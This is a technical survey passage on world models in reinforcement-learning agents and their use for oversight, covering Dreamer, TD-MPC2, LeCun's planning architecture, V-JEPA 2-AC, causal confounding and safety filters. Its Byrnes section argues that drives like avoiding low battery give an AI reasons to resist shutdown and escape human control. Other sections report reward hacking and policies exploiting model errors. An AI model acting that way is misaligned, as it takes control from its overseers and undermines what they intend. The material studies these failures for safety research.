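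None of these experiments removes the barrier around the policy itself. They measure how much the world model gains from training on reward, which probably depends on the amount of data. In the 2019 experiments, a model trained only to predict reward was not good enough for the policy to learn from. Hafner and colleagues thought reward prediction alone should suffice in principle with a large and varied dataset, and that learning from observations helps most when data is limited and rewards are rare. MuZero, which did not use reconstruction, trained on 20 billion Atari frames, compared with 200 million for DreamerV2.

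### Dropping the decoder

Reconstruction makes objective mismatch more likely, because the model uses capacity on whatever fills the screen. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) modifies DreamerV3 by putting a stop-gradient in front of the decoder, so that the reconstruction loss no longer shapes the latent state. The world model learns instead by predicting rewards, the end of the episode, the value function and the action that led from one observation to the next.

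On the same kind of control tasks, Burchi and Timofte report an average of 784.7 points for MuDreamer and 739.6 for DreamerV3. That lead may depend on the version of DreamerV3, since the scores that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues list for it on the same 20 tasks average 786. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars, MuDreamer averaged 517.0 and DreamerV3 83.6. DreamerV3's reconstructions showed the traffic in detail and lost the robot's body, while MuDreamer's showed the body against a blurred or single-colour background.

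Neither model would satisfy an overseer who cares about a cat walking behind the robot. DreamerV3 might show the cat but lose the robot arm that is about to hit it, and MuDreamer might blur out the cat along with everything else that doesn't affect the task. But on plain backgrounds, MuDreamer's decoder reconstructed the scene easily even though it had no influence on the latent state, so value and action prediction had preserved much of the visible scene in that state. MuDreamer's average score fell to 628.8 without value prediction, 648.0 without action prediction and 505.4 without either.

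TD-MPC2 moves further toward MuZero. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train an encoder h, a dynamics function, a reward model and a value function Q together on the loss

L = Σₜ λᵗ [ ‖zₜ′ − sg(h(sₜ′))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ]

The first term is the auxiliary loss common among MuZero's descendants, which ties the predicted latent state to the next observation. The other two are cross-entropies that measure the errors in predicted reward and value. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the target fixed, so that training moves the prediction toward the encoded observation and not the reverse. It does not shield any part of the model from the policy's gradients.

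A second loss trains TD-MPC2's policy prior, and a stop-gradient keeps that loss from changing anything else. The prior still affects the world model indirectly, through the value target qₜ. This target is the reward plus the discounted value of the action that the prior would take next, so a different prior would give the world model different targets to learn.

Unlike Dreamer, TD-MPC2 plans at run time by comparing sampled action sequences, some of which come from the policy prior. It beat DreamerV3 and other methods across 104 control tasks, most clearly on simulated dogs and humanoids. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s.

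In the version of TD-MPC2 that performs 80 tasks, a learned vector that identifies the current task feeds into all five components, including the dynamics function. This also matters for oversight, because the same state and action can lead to different predictions depending on whether the robot is clearing the table or laying it, even though the physics of the kitchen has not changed.

Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, another variant that does not reconstruct pixels, and notes that earlier attempts to remove reconstruction consistently underperformed on hard benchmarks.

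### Dreamer 4

The fourth version replaces its predecessors' small recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft using 2,541 hours of recorded human play and no practice in the game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond.

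Training has three phases. In the first, a tokenizer learns to compress video frames, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The dynamics model predicts by removing noise, which it learns to do by restoring corrupted frames. The two networks have 2 billion weights in total. This phase doesn't yet involve a policy or reward.

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues turn the world model into an agent. They insert *agent tokens* into the transformer alongside the image and action tokens. The agent tokens receive the current task, such as "mine iron ore", and small networks called *heads* predict actions and rewards from them. The policy head learns to predict what the human players did (*behaviour cloning*), and the reward head learns to predict when a task succeeds.

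An *attention mask* controls which tokens can read which. Agent tokens can read the image and action tokens, but not vice versa, so the current task has no direct effect on the predicted future, which depends only on past events and the actions. If the kitchen robot had this design, an overseer would get the same prediction for the same arm movement under two different tasks, which TD-MPC2 does not guarantee. Hafner and colleagues call the mask crucial for avoiding causal confusion, in which a predictor wrongly treats the agent's intentions as causes of events.

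The mask restricts what the predictor can read, but it doesn't stop gradients. Gradients from the cloning loss flow back from the policy head to the agent tokens, and from there into the image and action representations that those tokens read. Nothing in the published algorithm blocks them, and Hafner and colleagues describe this phase there as finetuning the world model. Human behaviour can therefore shape the predictor's weights, even though the task cannot enter its input. They keep applying the video prediction loss to preserve what the network learned in the first phase.

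The cloning and prediction losses also use different halves of the training sequences. The cloning loss uses only sequences in which the player accomplishes one of the tasks, while the prediction loss uses only a uniform sample of all play, "to avoid optimistic generations".

Suppose, for example, that half the lava-pit jumps across all recordings succeed, but that every jump in the successful recordings does, because players who fell in never finished the task. If a predictor were trained on equal numbers of jumps from all recordings and from only the successful recordings, three in every four jumps in its training data would succeed, so it would predict a 75 percent chance of survival. This error would come from selecting data by outcome, so no attention mask or stop-gradient would help. The error would also be biased towards the agent succeeding, which makes it worse than a random error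 for anyone who uses the predictor to judge whether a plan is safe.

In the third phase, the agent practises inside its own predictions. Each rollout begins from a recorded situation. The policy head picks the actions, the transformer predicts the frames, and the reward head scores the results. Reinforcement learning updates the policy head and a new value head, while the transformer stays frozen. The updates make an action more probable if its outcome beat the value head's estimate and less probable if it fell short. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a frozen copy of the cloned policy.

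*Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, a programmer's reproduction of Dreamer 4 on Hugging Face, shows the size of this change. For a simple task of catching a ball in a cup, the cloned agent and its world model are in a 507-megabyte file. The policy and value heads from the third phase are in a separate 7-megabyte file that loads on top.

Hafner and colleagues add in a footnote that updating the whole transformer in the third phase "provides small additional benefits" but takes more computation. It also requires continuing to apply the losses for prediction, the cloned policy and reward, so that those parts keep working. This is the closest any of the four papers comes to removing the barrier around the policy. Removing it apparently helps little in Minecraft, and reinforcement learning would damage the predictor without the protective losses.

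### Minecraft results

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 one-hour episodes in random worlds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning on top of the world model | After practice in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

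The agent found diamonds in 0.7 percent of episodes, or about seven times, but no earlier agent had done so from recordings alone. DreamerV3 also found diamonds, but it learned through 100 million steps of live play with simplified crafting commands, so the two results are not comparable. The largest relative improvement on the iron pickaxe comes from cloning on top of the world model, before any imagined practice. The policy's skill therefore depends heavily on features the network learned to predict video.

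People can also play inside the predictor, which tests it on actions that its own policy did not choose. A human player attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall or riding a boat, using a mouse and keyboard while the model generated the screen. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the larger version of a rival model called Oasis, and none in another called Lucid. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis modelling the game's mechanics poorly. Another possible explanation is that people who place a few blocks in the recordings usually go on to build something.

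Dreamer 4 needs action labels for only a small share of its video. With labels for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85 percent of the possible gain from labels on one measure of image accuracy and 100 percent on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, two regions of the game for which it had seen video but no labels, achieving 76 and 80 percent of the gain. A developer could therefore train a predictor mostly on video that no AI agent helped produce.

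The model's short memory, however, limits its use as a preview tool. It can take into account only the last 9.6 seconds, while finding a diamond takes about 20 minutes, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. An overseer could use it to see what the next swing of a pickaxe would do, but a rollout of the whole search for a diamond would lose track of anything out of view for long.

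### Which parts are separate

The table applies the six senses of separation to the four versions.

| Sense | DreamerV1 and V2 | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callable interface | Yes, with decoded images | Yes, with decoded images | Yes, and people can play in it |
| Prediction-only objective | Yes, counting reward as something to predict | Mostly; value gradients also contribute | In the first phase only |
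| Stop-gradient | Yes | For the actor, but apparently not for the critic | In the third phase only |
| Disjoint weights | Yes | Yes | No; only the heads are separate |
| Independent data | No | No | Yes, from human players |
| Actions computed through the model | No | No | No |

Over the Dreamer series, the predictor and the policy have come to share weights, but they are trained on more separate data. Even in the early versions, only the actor's weights are disjoint from the world model's, and the actor takes the world model's latent state as input, much as the controller of Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car did.

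The last row matters most for previews. An overseer can let a Dreamer policy act inside its world model and watch the decoded result, but this is a forecast of the agent's behaviour, not a plan the agent is following. The agent will act the same way even if the forecast is wrong. The policy also learned to score well inside this model, so it may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and the preview would contain the same errors.

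There seems to be no Dreamer 5 yet. Hafner has left Google DeepMind and now runs a robotics company, Embo. Other researchers have continued this line of work, often by changing the network that carries the memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a recurrent network, a transformer and a structured state-space model in that role. All three designs keep Dreamer's division into world model, critic and actor.

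*DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages of training a robot agent more cleanly than Dreamer 4 does. It first trains a transformer world model on unstructured play, without a specific task, then trains policies inside it, rewarding rollouts whose latent states resemble those of expert demonstrations. On a benchmark that gives a robot arm five instructions in a row, the agent completed 2.52 on average, compared with 2.34 for the next-best model-based agent. Because the world model comes first and serves many tasks, a developer could test its predictions before training any task policy.

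## Planning at run time with action-conditioned predictors

PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, had no trained policy. It chose every action by searching over its world model's predictions, so each action followed from a prediction and a stated objective. Yann LeCun argues that agents of this kind would be controllable and safe.

### Model-predictive control

Engineers call the method *model-predictive control*, or MPC. At every step, the controller does the following:

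1. Encode the latest observation as a state s₀.
2. Propose a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, up to a planning horizon of T steps.
3. Roll the world model forward: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. Add up the cost of the predicted states: F = Σₜ C(sₜ). A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.
5. Adjust the actions to lower F, and repeat from step 3 until F stops falling.
6. Carry out the first action only, then start again from a new observation.

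The last step, replanning, limits the damage from a poor model. If the kitchen robot's model slightly misjudges how far the arm will move, the next observation reveals the error and the next plan allows for it. But replanning can't undo an irreversible mistake, such as knocking the mug to the floor with the first action.

There are several ways to do step 5. If the model and the cost are both differentiable, the controller can use their gradient to adjust each action. Otherwise, it can sample. The *cross-entropy method* draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, draws the next batch from around them, and repeats.

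Model predictive control is much older than deep learning, and only the use of a learned model is new. LeCun (2022) points out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that since the 1950s control engineers have used models that predict the next state from the current state and action.

An MPC agent has the sixth kind of separation by construction, since it computes its actions through the model. Without a trained policy, it also has no policy gradient that could alter the model. Its policy in the broad sense, the whole map from observation to action, consists of the search, the cost function and the world model together.

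### LeCun's architecture

LeCun's 2022 position paper, which reports no experiments, describes a complete agent built around this loop. A *perception* module estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts how that state will change. An *actor* proposes action sequences and improves them. A *cost module* scores each present or predicted state with a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort", and a short-term memory stores the states and their costs. A *configurator* adjusts all the other modules for the task at hand.

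The cost has two parts:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are the *intrinsic cost*, which the designers fix in advance. LeCun's examples include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure at seeing people happy. The TC terms are a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost much as a value function predicts future reward. The configurator sets the weights u and v so the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. LeCun prefers specifying an objective to programming behaviour directly, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change.

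The agent in LeCun's full design can act in two modes. Mode-2 is model-predictive control (MPC). In Mode-1, a policy module acts immediately, without prediction, and the agent can train this module to copy the results of its own planning. The design therefore contains a policy, although planning comes first.

For the world model, LeCun proposes a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which encodes the present and future observations and learns to predict the second encoding from the first. This places it between Dreamer and MuZero. A JEPA doesn't have to reproduce every leaf on a tree, as a model that predicts pixels does, but it still predicts what the agent will observe rather than how much reward it will get.

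The paper doesn't fully separate the world model from the agent's goals. The configurator adjusts the model for each task, and the model's predictions cover "information relevant to the task at hand". They could omit a vase that is irrelevant to the task, as MuZero's could. LeCun also allows the gradient of the cost to flow back through the world model for both planning and learning. If that gradient changed the model's weights, the model could learn to predict low-cost futures instead of accurate ones.

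### V-JEPA 2-AC

The best-known test of these ideas on a real robot, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), keeps the parts more separate. This Meta project, on which LeCun worked, first trained a video encoder of up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. The network learned to predict the encodings of hidden patches of each video from the rest. With this objective alone, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every video the same encoding. To prevent that, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and a stop-gradient keeps the prediction error from training that copy directly.

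Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor with 300 million weights on top of it. They used under 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The clips include failures as well as successes, and training used no rewards or task labels. Each action is seven numbers describing the change in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. They trained the predictor to output the encoding of the next frame, and also to predict two steps ahead from its own output.

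To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z encodes the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted encoding after T actions, and z_goal encodes the picture. The bars add up the absolute differences between the two encodings.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, running each task ten times in each laboratory. For comparison, they fine-tuned Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot recordings, to imitate the Droid operators. The table gives average success rates in percent.

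| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

These results show that a planner with no trained policy can control a real arm in an unfamiliar room. They are not enough to conclude that planning beats imitation in general, because the two systems also use different encoders and were trained on different data before Droid.

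A second comparison held the planning method fixed and changed the predictor. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, on Droid and planned with it in one of the laboratories. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, and no attempt to pick up and place an object succeeded. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, even with ten times as many candidate actions, and succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the cup and 50 percent with the box. Picking up and placing an object takes 18 actions, so total planning time was about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

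Both planners looked only one action ahead in this comparison. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and then in place. Longer plans are less reliable and harder to search for, so much of the foresight came from people. The system was also sensitive to camera position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the model's best-scoring action pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as it should have been. Frequent replanning makes up for errors like this.

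V-JEPA 2-AC separates the world model from the policy more thoroughly than any other agent described so far. Its predictor was trained only to predict, using data that no AI policy collected, and the robot acts on its predictions. Anyone can input a proposed action and get the predicted result, but the output is a grid of about 360,000 numbers, not a picture.

### Guardrail costs

LeCun presents safety as a consequence of this design. The subtitle of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, promises systems that are "steerable and safe". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", whereas language models depend on fine-tuning. LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture show how this would work. The planner applies a task cost to the final predicted state and *guardrail costs* to the predicted states along the way:

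F = C_task(s_T) + Σₜ C_guard(sₜ)

Fine-tuning makes bad behaviour less likely, but a guardrail cost would penalise a harmful plan before the agent carried out any of it.

Suppose the kitchen robot can swing its arm over the cat in three seconds or go around in five. Each second adds one penalty point, and the guardrail adds ten for hitting the cat. The world model predicts a 30 percent chance of a hit on the short route. The expected penalty is then 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 points for the short route and 5 for the long one, so the robot goes around. If the model had predicted a 10 percent chance, the short route's penalty would have been 4 points and the robot would have taken it. The robot would also have taken the short route at the original 30 percent risk if the designers had set the penalty for a hit at only five points, since the total would have been 4.5.

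A guardrail therefore works only if the world model predicts the harm, the cost function detects it in the latent state, and the penalty is large enough. A hard limit, such as rejecting any plan with more than a 1 percent risk, would remove the third condition but not the first two. LeCun's slides describe guardrails as constraints, but his 2022 paper adds the costs together, and a sum always allows some trade-off between the task and the harm.

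V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't test the claim, because its planner scores plans only by how close the predicted result is to the goal picture. This might prevent some harm by accident. If the picture includes an intact vase, a plan that ends with the vase broken should score worse, provided the encoder registers the difference. But a plan would also score worse if the cat had moved since someone took the picture, and the score ignores any harm that leaves no visible trace at the end. The planner limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but this was because the predictor's training data contained few larger ones.

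LeCun is now trying to build such systems commercially. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI Labs plans to use action-conditioned world models "subject to safety guardrails" in areas such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said at the April lecture that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which "might be dangerous". His slides advise researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of MPC, and to use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or critic when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. He does not share many safety researchers' concern about human extinction, as he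 told Forlini (2026) in October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of brain-like AI, accepts much of LeCun's architecture but thinks its safety depends on a part that nobody knows how to build, the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that LeCun's paper covers the intrinsic cost in a few vague sentences, and that following them would probably produce an AI that tries to escape human control.

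Byrnes argues that an AI's self-regarding drives give it reasons to gain power over its situation. An AI that dislikes a low battery, for example, has a reason to make sure that people can't stop it from recharging. Pain and curiosity have similar effects. Safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the way very different goals make the same means useful, including resources and staying switched on. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and even the wish to design a better solar cell gives an AI similar reasons to gain power.

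LeCun also suggests social drives, such as pleasure at other people's joy. He doesn't explain in the paper how to build them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People could rate video frames on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" The designers could train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. But an AI that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, so that they praised it in their delirium, might get top marks on every question.

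The planner makes this kind of failure more likely because it searches for low-cost futures. If the frozen network gives an extremely good score to some strange situation, a capable planner will tend to find it. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films of happy people and discovers textures that score better on its own cost module than any real person could. The critic has a similar weakness because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience.

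LeCun's main safeguard is to make the intrinsic cost immutable, so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. This stops the agent from rewriting its objective, but it also preserves any mistakes in that objective. The meaning of a fixed cost function may also change, because its input is the latent state. If the perception module keeps learning, the same latent values may come to represent a different situation. Freezing the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did, would prevent this, but the agent could then never learn to perceive anything new.

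Byrnes acknowledges that he had to guess at the design. He also thinks the problem may well have a solution, since human brains somehow produce kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to him with changes to the architecture. Much of the disagreement depends on how capable the agent is. A robot arm that moves cups towards a goal picture has few ways to exploit its cost function, but Byrnes is concerned with systems that could do scientific research or invent new technology. For such systems, he wants other work on the architecture to stop until someone has solved the problem of the cost. He seems right that the architecture gives designers a place to specify what the agent should care about but leaves them to work out what that is.

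### What would happen if the agent did this?

Even a perfect cost function is no use to a planner without a predictor that estimates what would happen if the agent took a given action. Recordings show what happened when people chose to take that action, and their reasons for choosing it may not be recorded.

Suppose a company trains a predictor on 1,000 logged drives. In 100 of them there is an obstacle that the driver can see but the predictor can't. Drivers brake in 90 of those 100 drives, and in 10 of the other 900. When there is an obstacle, drivers crash 20 percent of the time if they brake and 90 percent of the time if they don't. Without an obstacle, nobody crashes.

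| | Obstacle | No obstacle | All drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 18 crashes in 90 | 0 in 10 | 18 in 100 (18%) |
| Driver does not brake | 9 crashes in 10 | 0 in 890 | 9 in 900 (1%) |

A predictor that fits these logs perfectly will predict an 18 percent chance of a crash after braking and a 1 percent chance otherwise. A planner that minimises predicted crashes will therefore never brake.

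Braking looks dangerous in the logs because it is a sign of an obstacle. But when the planner decides to brake, its decision does nothing to put an obstacle in the road. To find the effect of the action, one has to use the overall frequency of obstacles, which is 10 percent, and not their frequency among drivers who braked:

- P(crash | brake) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 18%
- P(crash | do(brake)) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2%

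The "do" marks an intervention, an action the agent imposes regardless of the hidden facts. The same calculation for not braking gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent. So braking cuts the risk from 9 percent to 2 percent, although in the logs the crash rate was 18 times as high when drivers braked. The human drivers crashed in 2.7 percent of drives, and the planner that learned from them would crash in 9 percent.

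*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar error in models that both predict and act. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a certain win, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion* and treat it as a separate problem from confounding in the observations. But the boxes and the braking example share a causal structure, in which a hidden fact influences both the recorded action and its outcome.

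They also simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The model had learned from an expert who favoured the best machine. When it treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on the best one in only one of three runs. When it treated those choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it came to favour the best machine in all three.

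More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. Ten thousand drives would give the same 18 and 1 percent, and Ortega and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the data contains every possible sequence of events. The calculation above worked because it used the number of obstacles, which is not among the predictor's inputs. The company could add a sensor that detects obstacles, and Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. It could also have test cars brake at random. In 1,000 such drives, about 10 of the 500 cars that braked and about 45 of the 500 that didn't would crash. This would give the right rates, but the crashes are a good reason to run the test in a simulator.

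The logged drives are independent of the agent's policy, but they depend on the drivers' policy, which is enough to bias the predictor. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car avoided this problem because its data came from random steering. Dreamer 4's attention mask keeps the agent's task out of the predictor, but it can't correct for information that a recorded player knew and that is missing from the predictor's input.

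LeCun's slides define a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. A predictor can take actions as input without meeting this definition, as the braking predictor does. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from human operators who may have seen more of the scene than its single camera captured. This probably matters little for predicting where the arm will go, which depends mostly on the command. It could matter more for grasping, because if operators closed the gripper only when they could see that the object was between its fingers, the predictor could learn that closing the gripper usually secures the object.

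### Causal models for language agents

The same problem affects software agents that use several tools. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027; released October 2026) considers agents such as a shop assistant that coordinates a payment service and a delivery service. Even if the agent has often seen a shipment follow a payment update, it may predict the wrong result when it makes the update itself.

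Song and Cai prove that, under intervention, even the best possible predictor of the logs has an average squared error at least as large as the squared gap between its prediction and the true average outcome. For a car that brakes, that gap is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16, and no amount of logged driving will reduce it. They also show that the error can spread from one module to the next and may grow or cancel out along the way.

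Their remedy, CausalCompose, records what each module does and how the others respond, and keeps a link between two modules if the response shows up in repeated trials. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks its prerequisites, predicts its effects through the links, and has the model revise the action if something is missing or conflicts. They prove that the system will find all the real links given enough trials, but not that it will reject false ones. The evidence also comes from actions the agent chose, so hidden influences on those choices could distort it.

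In a simulation, Song and Cai increased the strength of the hidden influence from zero to its maximum. The squared error of the ordinary predictor rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. They then compared agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a test of customer service. The table gives success rates in percent.

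| Agent | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Predictor trained on what usually follows | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

On two of the three tests, the agent did worse with the ordinary predictor than with no world model. CausalCompose did best on all three, but it also checks and blocks actions, so its results can't be attributed to better prediction alone. Song and Cai advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

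Giving agents the true causal structure helped substantially in retail, but in ALFWorld it added only one completed task out of 134. In a separate test on τ-bench, agents with the true structure succeeded 45 percent of the time. When Song and Cai highlighted the current goal in the prompt and left the causal information unchanged, the rate rose to 75 percent. A language model can give more or less weight to its world model's predictions, whereas an MPC planner has to act on them.

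## Oversight by previewing consequences

A planner compares predicted outcomes before it acts. An overseer could look at the same predictions and stop a bad plan while it is still only a plan. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action or a sequence of actions.
2. The world model rolls the proposal forward from the current situation.
3. A person watches the predicted outcome, or a program scores it.
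4. The overseer approves the proposal, blocks it or substitutes a safer action.

If the kitchen robot's next movement would hit the cat, the rollout should show the collision before the robot moves. Researchers have used versions of this procedure to teach agents what people want, block dangerous movements, test robot policies and check what a web agent is about to click.

### Judging imagined behaviour

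An agent that learns by trial and error has to cause accidents, such as breaking mugs, before it learns to avoid them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method from Berkeley and DeepMind that lets people judge imagined accidents instead. The method first trains a dynamics model on recordings of random behaviour. It then generates imagined clips, a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. Once the user is satisfied, the agent plans with both models.

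The program chooses its clips carefully, because the user's time is expensive. It searches for a sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability that the dynamics model gives to the sequence and J estimates how much the user's answer would teach the reward model. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. One looks for clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another for clips unlike any that the user has seen. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger. The fourth looks for the highest predicted reward, which can expose *reward hacking*, where the reward model gives high marks to behaviour that the user would reject.

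In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in the corner farthest from the trap, then started next to the trap when tested. Two comparison methods, which collected feedback only on the agent's real behaviour, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

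That result depended less on accurate rollouts than it might seem, because Reddy and colleagues set λ to zero on this task. A clip could therefore place the agent anywhere on the map, even where the dynamics model predicted it couldn't go. In a car-racing game, by contrast, ReQueST did best when every clip had to follow the dynamics model exactly. The users in all these tests were programs that always gave the right label.

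*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used feedback from real people to train an agent to eat three apples in a simulated arena with no walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay on it, producing 15,000 recordings for the dynamics model. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching 700 clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to rate how good every moment was.

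ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a model-free method, and all of its falls were caused by contractors' mistakes. The model-free agent learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes.

In a second arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the model-free agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST learned the task, because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

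The method needs people who can recognise danger, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways nobody can recognise. It also works best when danger approaches gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are few near misses to learn from.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Nobody can review every movement of a robot that acts 15 times a second, so a program has to do it. SafeDreamer adds a *safety cost* to the things that Dreamer's world model predicts. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, then maximise reward subject to a limit b on the total cost:

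maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

One version plans at run time by sampling many action sequences and predicting the reward and cost of each. It sets aside those that exceed the cost limit and favours those with the highest reward among the rest. If too few sequences meet the limit, it favours those with the lowest cost. Saving time therefore can't make up for hitting the cat, whereas it could in LeCun's planner, which added all the costs together. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tests. A faster version trains a policy in imagination to keep costs low and does not plan at run time, so an overseer has no plan to inspect.

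Some accidents become unavoidable before they are visible. A mug that has begun to tip off the table is still intact, but the robot may be too slow to catch it. *Latent safety filters* are meant to detect this point of no return. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive if the latent state z looks safe and negative if a failure has occurred. They then use the world model to learn

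V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

V(z) is roughly the worst safety score the robot will encounter from z onward, even if it acts as carefully as it can. Suppose the tipping mug has a score of 0.6 because nothing has broken yet, but every available action leads to a state with a V of −1. Then the current state's V is also −1, and the filter should have stepped in earlier. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's V is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over.

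In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red blocks without toppling them. In one run, the red blocks had fallen by step 28, but V had turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 runs, a Dreamer policy toppled a red block 36 percent of the time without the filter and 20 percent with it, and its success rate rose from 64 to 80 percent with the filter. A rival filter, at its stricter setting, allowed violations in 22 percent of runs but left the task unfinished in 70 percent, so it would look almost as good only if accidents alone were counted.

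Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. To get a clumsy policy, they trained it on demonstrations with a bag they had secretly sealed. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, a drop of 63.6 percent, and most of the remaining spills were small. When a person operated the arm by remote control, the same filter slowed some movements and blocked a sharp upward pull.

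A filter of this kind needs a world model that it can call, but the policy doesn't have to use that model. The filter checks the robot's next action, whatever process produced it. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes its constraint from an image supplied at run time, so an overseer can change what counts as a failure.

### Testing robots in a video model

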